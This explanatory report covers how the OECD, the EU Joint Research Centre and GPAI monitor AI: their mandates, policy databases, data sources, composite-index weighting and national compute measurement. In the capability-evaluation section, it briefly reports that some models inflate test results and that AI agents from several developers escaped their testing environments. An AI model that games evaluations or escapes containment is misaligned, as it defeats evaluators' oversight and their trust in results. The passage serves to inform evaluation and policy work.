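# Intergovernmental AI monitoring by the OECD, the EU Joint Research Centre and the Global Partnership on AI

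## The three bodies and the kinds of thing they measured

Intergovernmental AI monitoring means collecting comparable information about artificial intelligence for several governments. Three such efforts began between 2018 and 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened an online AI Policy Observatory. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a monitoring programme called AI Watch. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which grew out of a Canadian and French proposal, brought officials and outside experts together on joint projects. Between them, the three have tracked national AI policies, investment, the share of firms that use AI, computing capacity and incidents. They also twice rated what AI systems can do, using test results that others had published.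 None ran its own tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### The founding mandates

The OECD has 38 member countries, and the European Union takes part in its work. It can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on its members, and Recommendations, which are not, although governments that adhere to a Recommendation are expected to do their best to carry it out. On 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. Its recommendation on international co-operation calls on governments to encourage "internationally comparable metrics to measure AI research, development and deployment", use such metrics themselves, and gather evidence on how far countries have put the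 principles into practice. Ministers also instructed the OECD's digital policy committee to develop its measurement framework for AI policy further.

The clause covers research, development and deployment, which are activities of companies and countries. It does not cover what the resulting models can do, unless one reads "development" very broadly. When the OECD revised the Recommendation in May 2024, it replaced "metrics" with "indicators" (numbers that statisticians collect in the same way across countries or years so that they can compare them) and left the clause's scope unchanged. The revision also added the phrase "capabilities and limitations", but in the principle on transparency, as information that those who build or run AI systems should provide.

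The Observatory was the OECD's main tool for carrying out the 2019 text. The OECD planned to open it in late 2019 but launched it on 26–27 February 2020, at the first meeting of its network of AI experts. The website combines AI data with a live database of national strategies and policies, which governments can update themselves. Two officials who spoke at the launch saw policies as the thing to compare. Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, said that policymakers need comparative material from other countries to cite in their own discussions. Michael Schoenstein, a German official in charge of strategic foresight, warned that without a shared understanding of AI "we don't know what we are measuring" and governments cannot judge whether their policies work.

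The Joint Research Centre is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no member countries. It does research for the rest of the Commission and for the EU's member states. It makes no rules, and AI Watch gave it no power to demand data from companies. Two Commission documents of 2018 set out what the monitoring should cover, and they differ. In April, the Commission complained in its communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* that many debates about AI rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions". It promised to monitor the uptake of AI across the economy, shifts in industry, the labour market and the law, and to "benchmark the technical capabilities of AI components and systems" to give a realistic picture of where the technology stood.

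By December the emphasis had moved to investment. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), prepared with the member states, Norway and Switzerland, aimed for public and private spending on AI in the EU to exceed €20 billion in total over 2018–2020 and then rise towards €20 billion a year. Tracking progress required figures on spending and use, which the governments requested. During 2019 they and the Commission were to agree on "common indicators to monitor AI uptake and development in the Union", with the support of AI Watch. The annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), added "comparable benchmarks for uptake" and, in a footnote, assigned AI Watch to build AI indexes. These monitoring passages do not repeat the April promise to benchmark AI systems.

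Alessandro Annoni, who led the digital economy unit at the Joint Research Centre, quoted both mandates in a November 2019 presentation, *AI Watch* (Annoni, 2019). He listed eight tasks for the programme: the evolution of AI technology, the landscape of AI research and industry, investment, uptake by sector, Europe's share of the robotics market, national initiatives, AI in public services, and an index. He also listed difficulties that help in judging the figures that followed. There was no universal definition of AI, there were several rival observatories and a "tsunami" of some 400 reports a year, and no official statistics were fit for the purpose, with a survey on AI perhaps three years away. AI Watch ended in 2022. Its dashboards are still open on the European Commission's *AI Watch* page, but their data has not been updated since 2020.

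GPAI had the loosest mandate. In June 2018 the leaders of Canada and France announced that they wanted an international panel on AI. Under the mandate published by Canada's Prime Minister that December, the panel would have written reports and assessments at its members' request. The two countries and their partners launched it under its new name on 15 June 2020, with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set four themes for its working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founders also asked the experts to look at uses of AI against COVID-19. The statement has no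 clause on measurement, and the closest it comes is the founders' hope that GPAI's work, alongside the OECD's, would strengthen the evidence base for policy.

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the partnership assesses "scientific, technical and socio-economic information relevant to understanding AI impacts", and its projects may include building datasets and tools. The document rules out work on national defence, and membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The partnership joined forces with the OECD in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries as well as the EU, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

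### Five kinds of measurement

"Measuring AI" can mean at least five things, and much of the confusion about these bodies comes from running them together.

Inputs are the money, skills, data and compute (the hardware and software used to train and run AI) that go into AI. Venture capital is a typical input measure. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that AI firms received $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion invested worldwide, or 61%, up from 30% in 2022. Firms in IT infrastructure and hosting alone received $109.3 billion of this. These figures are good evidence of where investors expect growth, but they don't measure how well companies used the money.

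Policy measurement records what governments have announced or enacted. The Observatory's policy database covers almost 70 countries, according to the OECD, and an official can use it to see, for instance, which countries have a national strategy and how each one developed it. An entry is evidence that a government adopted a policy, but not that the policy had any effect.

Adoption is usually measured by the adoption rate, the share of firms or public bodies that say they use AI under a stated definition. The OECD (2026) put it at 20.2% of firms in 2025 across the member countries with data, up from 8.7% in 2023. The definition matters a great deal because a company in which a few clerks use a chatbot and a company that has rebuilt its production around AI can both report using AI.

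Effects are what happens in the world because people use AI, such as harm or changes in jobs or productivity. Incidents count as effects. The OECD drew up a common framework with 29 criteria to make reports of harm comparable between countries. It is meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and assess current and emerging risks. Incident counts necessarily come late, because somebody has to suffer harm, or come close to it, and somebody else has to notice and record it.

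The last kind of measurement is model capability, or what an AI model can do. The OECD worked for five years on its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI systems with human abilities to help policymakers in education, employment and other fields. The indicators are based on existing research, and the OECD did not run its own tests of frontier models.

Measures of the other four kinds can completely fail to reflect a change in model capability. If a developer trained a model that could break into well-defended computer networks and kept it inside the company for some months, investment statistics would include the cost of the hardware, but only combined with the firm's other purchases. The model's adoption rate would be zero, no incident would have occurred, and no government would have passed a law about it. Outsiders could learn of the new ability only by testing the model or relying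 on the word of someone who had.

### What a capability evaluation involves

In a capability evaluation, evaluators give a model tasks under set conditions to find out what it can do, including what it could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. If a government wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, its evaluators first have to design tasks with a clear measure of success. They might build a copy of a small company network, leave known security holes in it, hide a file there, and count an attempt as successful if the model retrieves the file without help.

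Evaluators also need access to the model. Developers keep most frontier models on their own servers, so outside evaluators depend on them for access, especially before release, when the results can still affect the decision to release. Ordinary access may not be enough, because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which hides abilities without removing them. Evaluators may therefore ask for a version with fewer safeguards, to approximate what a determined attacker could get by working around them.

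The next stage, elicitation, requires much of the skill, because evaluators must try to draw out the model's best performance. They give it software tools, rewrite the instructions, let it work through many steps, and repeat each task many times. Poor elicitation makes a strong model look weak, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure, which shows only that the model did not manage the task under those conditions. Afterwards the evaluators read through what the model did to check that it solved the problem and did not exploit a flaw in the test. They also need a comparison for the score, such as the results of human specialists on the same tasks, or of beginners with and without the model's help.

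A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is a simpler instrument. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it and compare the score with earlier ones. Evaluators often include benchmarks in a larger evaluation. But a published score usually comes from whatever version and settings the tester had available, and the benchmark may consist of schoolbook questions that have little to do with the danger a government is worried about.

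Experts writing on the OECD's blog, in their own names and not the organisation's, acknowledge that evaluation has weaknesses. Lee Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (July 2026) cites a finding from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance. Some models produce inflated results, and some test settings differ too much from real ones. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), by Catherine Régis, Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, adds that people may know an AI system can help with certain cyber tasks but be unable to estimate how many more attacks will follow across an economy. It also describes recent incidents in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing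 environments. Evaluators therefore need a secure testing environment as well as engineers, specialists, computing power and the developer's co-operation. Evaluation gives an imperfect answer to a narrow question, but that question can't be answered with statistics on investment or adoption.

### Words with two meanings

In this report, GPAI always means the Global Partnership on AI. But in discussions of the EU's AI Act, the abbreviation stands for "general-purpose AI", the broad class of models behind chatbots and similar products, so this report always spells out that term.

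"AI capabilities" is equally ambiguous. The OECD uses "capabilities" in its Capability Indicators to mean what AI systems can do. But the OECD (2026) also describes its OECD.AI Index as measuring "national AI capabilities", meaning the resources and conditions a country has for developing and using AI. The index is a composite index, which combines several rescaled and weighted indicators into one score. A country could score highly on it without hosting a frontier model, so "national AI capacity" is a clearer name for what it measures. Similarly, the "comparable benchmarks for uptake" in the EU's 2018 plan were reference figures for the use of AI, not tests of models.

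### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2018 | The European Commission promises to monitor AI uptake and to benchmark the technical capabilities of AI systems. |
| 6 December 2018 | Canada and France publish a mandate for an international panel on AI, the forerunner of GPAI. |
| 7 December 2018 | The Commission publishes the Coordinated Plan, with AI Watch to support common indicators of uptake. |
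| 22 May 2019 | OECD ministers adopt the Recommendation on AI, including its measurement clause. |
| 26–27 February 2020 | The OECD launches the AI Policy Observatory. |
| 15 June 2020 | GPAI starts work with 15 founding members. |
| 2022 | AI Watch ends; the Joint Research Centre's Scientific AI Hub later takes its place. |
| 3 May 2024 | OECD ministers revise the Recommendation; "metrics" becomes "indicators". |
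| 3–4 July 2024 | GPAI and the OECD announce at a summit in New Delhi that they are joining forces. |
| 2025 | The OECD publishes its AI Capability Indicators. |
| 19 February 2026 | The OECD publishes the technical paper for the OECD.AI Index. |

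## How the OECD observatory records national policies and scores countries

Most of the OECD's information on national AI policies comes from the governments that made them. The OECD developed the Observatory's original policy database with the European Commission, according to the OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies*. The Commission could also use such a database, since AI Watch was reporting on EU countries' national strategies.

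The OECD has since replaced that database with the Policy Navigator, also known as the Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN). The OECD says the Navigator covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. Because the 80 includes organisations, it is not directly comparable with the "almost 70 countries" that the OECD gives elsewhere. The partnership with the Commission continues. *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an EU-funded OECD report, reviews what member states had done under the EU's 2018 plan and its successor. The OECD intends to add the initiatives from that project to the Navigator.

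### How a policy enters the database

Each participating country or intergovernmental organisation has a contact point who submits its initiatives, and OECD analysts also add and revise entries. The OECD (2025) asks visitors to the Navigator's front page to report national initiatives missing from the list.

The OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025) has an entry on itself that illustrates the recording process. A contact point created the entry on 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it on 25 December. They recorded its category (intergovernmental policy frameworks), type (the catch-all "other"), status (active), start year (2019) and legal effect (non-binding), and added a short description. The initiative overview field still read "To be determined" after the December update.

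Fields like these help an official find, for example, every binding measure that began after 2023. But the entry has no information on funding, staff or results, and it shows that an analyst edited it without showing what the analyst checked. When the OECD introduced the Navigator, it promised faster publication and a visible update time for each entry, but it did not describe any check on whether governments had carried out the policies they listed.

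The Observatory also groups policies by the OECD AI Principles, but the number in each group depends largely on the sorting rule. In August 2022 the OECD listed 170 initiatives under the theme of values-based principles for trustworthy AI, among them Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It included any regulation that might build trust. Susan Aaronson, a researcher at George Washington University who was auditing the database at the time, counted only initiatives with words such as "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in the title. In *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, an extract from her study, she reports finding 41, or 5% of all initiatives in the database. She acknowledged that her test missed relevant measures with plainer names, such as American guidance on products with surveillance functions.

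### What a count of policies leaves out

Aaronson's audit is the most detailed outside check on the database, although it predates the Navigator. According to George Washington University's *Analysis finds most countries are failing to report*, she examined 814 initiatives from 62 governments and found that governments had evaluated less than 1% of them, which is eight at most. Some evaluations may not appear on the OECD's site, so the true share could be higher, but anyone relying on the database would have had almost no evidence about which policies worked.

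She also compared entries with governments' own websites. According to George Washington University's *Building Trust in AI* (2023), some claims did not match, some links were dead, and in some cases she found no sign that the government had done anything. A dead link is weak evidence of inaction, since ministries often reorganise their websites, but it leaves readers unable to confirm the entry.

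Even the number of policies was uncertain. Aaronson set aside blank records and duplicates, but some duplicates were hard to spot. Argentina's national plan appeared twice with the same title and description. Australia's AI scholarships for doctoral students also appeared twice, but with different titles and descriptions, so a search for identical text would have missed them. Other entries were much older than the current interest in AI. Italy listed a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969, and Belgium listed a microelectronics centre whose research began in 1984. Both may well matter to AI today, but they are little evidence of how a government responded to AI. One Portuguese entry concerned a programme to simplify administrative procedures, and Aaronson found no mention of AI in it.

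Growth in the total is therefore hard to interpret. The increase from 814 initiatives in 2022 to over 1,300 reflects new policies, but also new participants (seven countries, including Armenia and Uzbekistan, joined soon after Aaronson collected her data) and perhaps better reporting by existing ones. The total also ignores the size of each initiative. If one government lists ten workshops for small firms and another lists a single computing programme that costs €2 billion, the first is counted as having ten times as many initiatives.

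In 2025 New Zealand became the last OECD member to publish an AI strategy, according to a post listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, so having a strategy no longer distinguishes members. Governments differ more in what they do afterwards. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports that the OECD's 2026 review of digital government found countries tend to be better at setting direction than at implementation and monitoring. The review covers digital government in general, but it names AI adoption as one of the main areas where this gap is visible. The policy database is most complete for strategies and frameworks, the work governments already do best.

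### Data from private partners

The Observatory relies heavily on companies and research databases for data on activity outside government. In a methodological note on its "Trends & data" pages, the OECD described nine suppliers: Microsoft Academic Graph and Scopus for publications, LinkedIn and Adzuna for skills and jobs, Preqin for investment, GitHub for software, Coursera for online courses, Google Trends for searches and Event Registry for news. The AI Lab at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia built the charts. None of the suppliers collected its data to compare countries, and much of the note describes the corrections this required.

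A country's publication count depends heavily on the counting rules. The database's software tags each paper with fields of study, and the OECD counts a paper as AI if a tag falls under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". A computer vision paper with neither tag is not counted, so the OECD considers its totals conservative. It then divides credit for each paper equally among its authors. If four authors work in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States receives 4/6 of a paper, and China and France receive 1/6 each. Under the original rules, work by a multinational company counted for the country of its headquarters, so a paper from an American firm's Zurich laboratory would have counted for the United States, not Switzerland.

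The OECD now uses OpenAlex, an open database that succeeded Microsoft's. According to the OECD's note on *OpenAlex*, only about 51% of AI publications have information on authors' institutions. A country whose journals record affiliations badly will look weaker than it is, though gaps spread evenly across countries would not distort comparisons. OpenAlex also shows a drop in publications in 2024, which the OECD attributes mostly to one-off changes in how OpenAlex processes its data. A reader who looked only at the chart could easily mistake the drop for a decline in research.

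The OECD scores the quality of papers even more crudely, dividing a paper's citations by its age, which it calculates as the coming year minus the year of publication. A score of 0.828 or less is low quality, a score above 0.946 is high, and anything between is medium. For a paper published in 2020 and scored in 2026, the divisor is 7. Five citations give 0.71 (low), six give 0.86 (medium) and seven give 1.0 (high), so two more citations over seven years move a paper from the lowest group to the highest.

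The note also describes how the OECD sorted research papers by AI Principle. For each principle, staff drew up a list of keywords of high and standard relevance. The first-stage score for a paper was

score = H + 0.3 × K + c₁ + c₂

where H and K are the numbers of high-relevance and standard keywords in the paper's title, abstract and keyword list. The terms c₁ and c₂ are cosine similarities, which measure how alike two texts are, with 1 as the maximum. The first compares the paper with the keyword list and the second compares it with the OECD's guidance on the principle. A paper with three high-relevance and five standard keywords and similarities of 0.4 and 0.3 would score 3 + 1.5 + 0.7 = 5.2, nearly all of it from keywords. The 10,000 highest-scoring papers for each principle became training material for a classifier, which asked people to label further examples as it learned. The human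 labels should have corrected some mistakes, but the starting set favoured papers that use the OECD's vocabulary over papers that address the same problem in technical terms.

Skills data come from what LinkedIn members write about themselves. LinkedIn finds the 50 skills most characteristic of an occupation, and if four of them belong to its AI group, AI skill penetration is 4/50, or 8%. The group includes machine learning but also data structures, which programmers learn whether or not they work on AI. Countries normally qualify only if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of their workforce. The OECD made exceptions for China, Germany and India because of their economic weight, but advises caution with their figures. Adzuna's data on job advertisements covered 16 countries and only IT occupations, so they would have excluded a hospital's advertisement for a radiologist with AI experience.

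The investment figures have larger gaps. Working mostly by hand, the OECD and Preqin identified 20,942 deals involving an AI firm among about 170,000 venture capital deals between 2012 and 2020. Deals found by automated keyword searches of company descriptions made up 14% of the value, which matters because start-ups have an obvious reason to describe themselves as AI companies. The OECD then removed deals in which money passed between investors without reaching the firm, leaving 20,549.

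No amount was published for 18% of deals for American start-ups and 63% of deals for Chinese ones. Where it could, the OECD estimated the missing amount using the median of similar deals from the same country, year and stage of funding. These estimates raised the American total by 5% and the Chinese total by 11%. The median is a cautious choice because one enormous deal can't distort it, but for the same reason it will understate the total if some of the undisclosed deals were enormous.

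GitHub supplied a list of more than 500,000 public repositories (project folders) of AI code, which it identified from labels their owners had confirmed. The list omits private code, which includes most of what the leading AI companies write. The Google Trends chart shows countries side by side, even though the OECD rescales each country's series separately and states that comparisons between countries are not valid.

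### From 28 indicators to one score

The OECD.AI Index compresses this kind of information into a score for each member country. It has 28 indicators, some from the Observatory's existing data and some new, and one of its inputs is an estimate of public cloud compute for AI, the subject of the OECD paper that The Living Library's *The geography of AI compute* introduces. The indicators fall into five areas, which match the Recommendation's five requests to governments:

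- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI
- shaping governance and policy that work across borders
- building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market
- international co-operation for trustworthy AI

In an earlier version of its *AI Index* page, the OECD proposed a broader index that would cover all ten principles, including those on how AI systems should behave, and capture trust and environmental impact. The narrower scope of the finished index makes some sense, because a government can more reasonably answer for its research budget than for the transparency of every AI product on its market. The index was also meant to inform the 2024 review of the principles, but it came out almost two years after ministers had revised them. An expert group, with members from Stanford, the Joint Research Centre and elsewhere, met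 eight times over two years, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work.

In the technical paper, the OECD describes five operations that turn raw numbers into a score. They are standard for composite indices, and the OECD and the Joint Research Centre wrote a widely used handbook on them in 2008. Harmonisation brings figures from different countries to a common definition and unit. Imputation replaces missing values with estimates, perhaps based on an earlier year or similar countries. Normalisation puts dollars, percentages and counts on the same scale, weighting sets how much each indicator matters, and aggregation combines the results. Statisticians have several defensible options at each step.

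The index's layered structure also weights its indicators, though less visibly. Each area is divided into sub-components, which may contain one indicator or several. Suppose an index gave equal weight to its five areas, and one area had two equally weighted sub-components, the first with one indicator and the second with four. The single indicator would carry 10% of the final score and each of the four only 2.5%, even though nobody had decided that it was four times as important.

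The OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024 and tested how far they depended on its methods, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the paper. It mainly found that scores differ greatly between countries and between areas. The OECD's current *AI Index* page presents results by area and by country, but says the index is "not intended as a country ranking". It also advises care in interpreting changes from year to year, because the indicators and data may change. Journalists and ministers will probably rank the countries anyway, and a small example shows how little it can take to reverse the order of two countries.

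### A worked example

Arvia and Bresk are invented countries in an invented group. Arvia has more research and investment, while Bresk has more workers with AI skills. To rescale the figures, statisticians often use the min–max method:

rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest country in the group then receives 0 and the highest 1.

| Indicator | Lowest and highest in the group | Arvia | Bresk | Arvia, rescaled | Bresk, rescaled |
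|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers per million people | 20 and 220 | 180 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Venture capital in AI per person | $0 and $500 | $300 | $200 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Workers with AI skills | 1% and 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, each score is the plain average. Arvia receives (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.53 and Bresk (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.50, so Arvia leads.

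Suppose the statisticians decide that skills matter most and give them half the weight, with a quarter each for papers and investment. Arvia's score becomes 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45. Bresk's becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.58, which puts it well ahead. If the other two indicators share the remaining weight equally, Bresk overtakes Arvia once skills carry more than about 37% of the weight, only slightly more than the original third. The data for both countries are unchanged, and neither set of weights is wrong, because the weights reflect different views of what a country needs.

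Rescaling can have the same effect. If the weights are equal again and a third country's research output raises the highest value for papers from 220 to 420, Arvia's rescaled value for papers falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and Bresk's from 0.30 to 0.15. Their overall scores become 0.40 and 0.45, so Bresk overtakes Arvia because of the change in the third country.

Combining the values with a geometric mean, as some indices do, removes the gap. For three indicators, this mean is the cube root of their product, and it penalises a country for being very weak in one area. Here the product is 0.096 for both countries, so they tie at 0.46.

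Missing data can matter even more. If Bresk had no survey of skills, its strongest area, and the statisticians filled the gap with a group average of 3%, its rescaled value for skills would be 0.40 instead of 0.80. Its score would fall to 0.37 with equal weights, and it would rank below Arvia even with the weights that favour skills.

Sensitivity tests, like those the OECD ran, repeat the calculation under different assumptions to see which results hold. They can show that two countries are too close to separate, but they can't determine the right weights, because that is a judgement about priorities. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) explains that Stanford University's index has 42 indicators with weights from an expert panel, and that users can change those weights. For most purposes, a government would learn more from the separate indicators than from the total. Bresk's ministers need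 to know that their country is short of research, which they can't learn from a score of 0.50.

### Model capability in the index

In its one-line description of the index, the OECD lists five areas: "national AI capabilities", policy implementation, research and development, infrastructure, and jobs and skills. None of them covers what an AI model can do, as "national AI capabilities" means a country's AI capacity. The research area comes closest, since money and good researchers help to produce better models, but a high score there doesn't show what those models can do.

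A low score can also mislead, because firms and criminals in the country may use the strongest foreign models over the internet. What they can do with those models depends far more on the models and their safeguards than on how many AI papers the country publishes.

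## How the OECD's 2023 blueprint measures national AI compute

The estimate of public cloud compute in the OECD.AI Index developed from the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), a guide for governments that want to know how much computing power they have for AI and how much they need. Many governments had published AI strategies without checking either. The abstract on the OECD's website says that no country has data on its national AI compute capacity, while the version of the paper reissued in June 2023 says only that no country has "sufficient data".

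An expert group started work on measuring AI compute in April 2021. When the paper appeared, the group's co-chairs were Keith Strier of NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic; and Tamsin Heath of the UK government's digital department. Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting, and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, contributed. The group also included people from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Intel and IBM, so several members worked for companies that sold AI computing equipment and held the best data on it. The OECD's digital policy committee approved the paper on 23 December 2022, and the OECD published it on 28 February 2023.

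### What counts as AI compute

The experts found no standard definition, so they wrote one after eight meetings, interviews with more than 25 specialists and a survey. In the OECD paper, they define AI compute as one or more "stacks" of hardware and software that run specialised AI work efficiently. The layers of a stack are processors, memory, storage, the network between them and the software on top, all working together. "Specialised" refers mainly to chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, so they suit neural networks. Ordinary processors can run the same programs, but they take longer and use more electricity.

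The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a giant data centre, a university cluster and a student's laptop. The OECD argues that even a good laptop can widen access to AI. However, a national total based on this definition would combine machines whose power differs by a factor of many thousands.

The experts also distinguish between training, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers over many cycles until it performs well, and inference, in which people use the finished model. A training run needs far more compute than a single inference. But inference usually takes more compute in total over a model's life, because developers train a model only a few times, while its users may run it millions of times. A country could therefore have plenty of compute for using AI and none suitable for training a large model.

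### Three questions and three dimensions

The OECD recommends that a national compute plan establish how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries.

The blueprint groups what a government should examine under three dimensions. Capacity means the availability and use of compute. Effectiveness covers people, policy, innovation and access, since compute is of little use if nobody knows how to run it or researchers can't afford the fees. Resilience covers security, sovereignty and sustainability, including whether chip supplies could fail and whether the electricity grid can meet demand.

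For capacity, the OECD proposes measuring supply and demand now, estimating both for the future, and then monitoring them continuously. Each stage consists of questions for officials to answer:

| Stage | Supply | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Current | How much compute is in the country, how much of it suits AI, and who provides it? | Which sectors need it, for which applications, and for training or inference? |
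| Future | What advances in chips, networks and software do specialists expect? | Which new industries or applications will need a lot of compute? |
| Ongoing | How much equipment will become obsolete, and how much can its owners upgrade? | Can existing capacity adapt to new applications? |

The OECD gives no formula for converting the answers into an amount of compute. A health ministry that expects hospitals to use AI to read scans could not use the blueprint to calculate how many chips they would need. This is partly because compute needs depend on what a government wants to achieve. The OECD contrasts "scaling up", which means investing in a few large systems for the most demanding models, with "scaling out", which means buying many smaller systems for students and researchers. Thailand and Indonesia have tended to scale out, with government support for clusters at several universities.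 A country with one cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have the same total as a country with a hundred clusters of 100, but only the first could attempt a very large training run.

### Counting supercomputers

To show what existing data could offer, the OECD used the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers that began in 1993. Machines qualify through Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations, and the list records the highest speed each one achieves. In November 2022 it included machines in 34 economies, and the ranking of countries depended on what one counted:

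| | Machines | Share of machines | Share of total performance | Average machine, relative to the list's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 162 | 32% | 11% | 0.3 |
| United States | 127 | 25% | 44% | 1.7 |
| Japan | 31 | 6% | 13% | 2.1 |

China had the most machines, but the United States had four times China's share of total performance. The last column is the share of performance divided by the share of machines. By that measure, the average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. The fastest machine, Frontier in the United States, reached 1,102 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). That was about 630 times the speed of the leading machine in November 2009.

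Summing performance improves on a simple count, but it treats ten small machines as equal to one large one. The OECD warns against this because operators can't run one job across several supercomputers. A training run that takes 30 days on a 1,000-petaflop machine would take 300 days on a 100-petaflop machine, if the model fitted into memory at all, and nine more 100-petaflop machines elsewhere in the country would not speed it up. But ten research groups with smaller projects might be better off with the ten machines.

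Linpack is a poor measure of AI performance because it uses 64-bit arithmetic. Scientists need that precision for simulations, but developers mostly train neural networks with less precise numbers, which modern AI chips process much faster. Two machines with the same Linpack score can therefore differ greatly in how fast they train a model. The list also doesn't separate AI machines from those used for weather forecasting or physics. According to *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), most of the recent growth in generative AI has relied on company clusters and the public cloud, not on scientific supercomputers.

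Owners also choose whether to submit their machines to the list. China's 11% counts only the machines that Chinese operators submitted, so its actual share may have been much higher. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Chinese national supercomputing centre held first place by June 2026. The list alone doesn't show whether such a change reflects new equipment or a new willingness to report it.

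### The 2022 survey

In March and April 2022 the expert group surveyed people with knowledge of AI compute. The main text of the OECD paper mentions 118 complete responses, but according to the annex that figure includes partly completed surveys, and only 78 people answered the question about measurement. Of those 78, 27% said that their organisation measured how much AI compute it had, 22% that it used some metrics but not regularly, and 31% that it had no metrics or tools for this, while 20% didn't know.

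About 21 respondents measured their compute, 24 did not, and 40 skipped the question. The true share of all 118 respondents who measured their compute could be from 18%, if none of those 40 did, to 52%, if all of them did.

The sample was also unrepresentative. The survey targeted specialists, who are more likely than most people to work somewhere that tracks computing, and 64% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 250 people. Only 5%, about six people, were in Asia, even though Japan and China came second and third in the Top500 by performance. The results suggest that measuring AI compute was far from routine even among specialists in large organisations, but they can't show how common it was in any particular country.

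Of the 77 people who answered about cost, 37% didn't know what share of their organisation's spending went on AI compute. Cost was still the most common barrier to getting more compute, named by 44%, compared with 20% for expertise and 13% for availability.

### Obstacles to a national total

Even with better records, governments would have to agree on which compute belongs to which country before they could produce national figures. A French company might rent chips from an American provider whose data centre is in Ireland. The OECD leaves it to governments to decide what counts as domestic. Counting by location suits a regulator enforcing national law on a data centre, while counting by user suits a ministry checking whether local researchers have enough compute. But if each country chose the rule that gave it the highest total, France, the United States and Ireland could all count the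 same chips. Supercomputers shared between countries are also hard to assign. European governments jointly fund some through the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of €7 billion for 2021–2027, and researchers from many countries use them.

Much of the equipment that runs AI also does other work, and the OECD found few estimates of AI's share. Google reported that machine learning accounted for less than 15% of its energy use between 2019 and 2021. A large cloud provider that wanted to stay anonymous estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. It put training at 3–4.5% and inference at 4–4.5%, although these add up to only 7–9%. About 40% of the AI spending went on ordinary processors, so counting only GPUs would have missed much of this spending.

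Those estimates are several years old, and AI use has grown enormously since. The companies could supply better ones, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that the big cloud providers still don't publish separate revenue and profit figures for AI and traditional services. They have commercial reasons not to, since rivals could use detailed figures to work out their costs and customers. Because the market is so concentrated, one company's refusal can leave a large gap in the data.

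There is also no single unit for adding up a country's AI compute. Calculations per second leave out memory and the network between chips, either of which can slow a training run. A chip that excels at one task may be mediocre at another. The OECD concluded that the complexity of AI systems had made a single unit impossible, and suggested that countries could instead count systems by broad performance class. A minister would find "two systems of the top class" easier to understand than a total in petaflops, but two countries with very different machines could report the same count.

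### What the annexes list

In an annex, the OECD reviews 13 existing datasets and indices that could help to measure compute. Some of these share data. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index combines Top500 data with internet speeds and exports such as chips, and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index uses the Top500 along with telecommunications data. A government that consulted both indices and the Top500 itself might think that three independent sources supported the same result, when they partly repeated the same list. Other entries, such as Cisco's forecasts of internet traffic and the International Energy Agency's figures on electricity use in data centres, contain nothing specific to AI.

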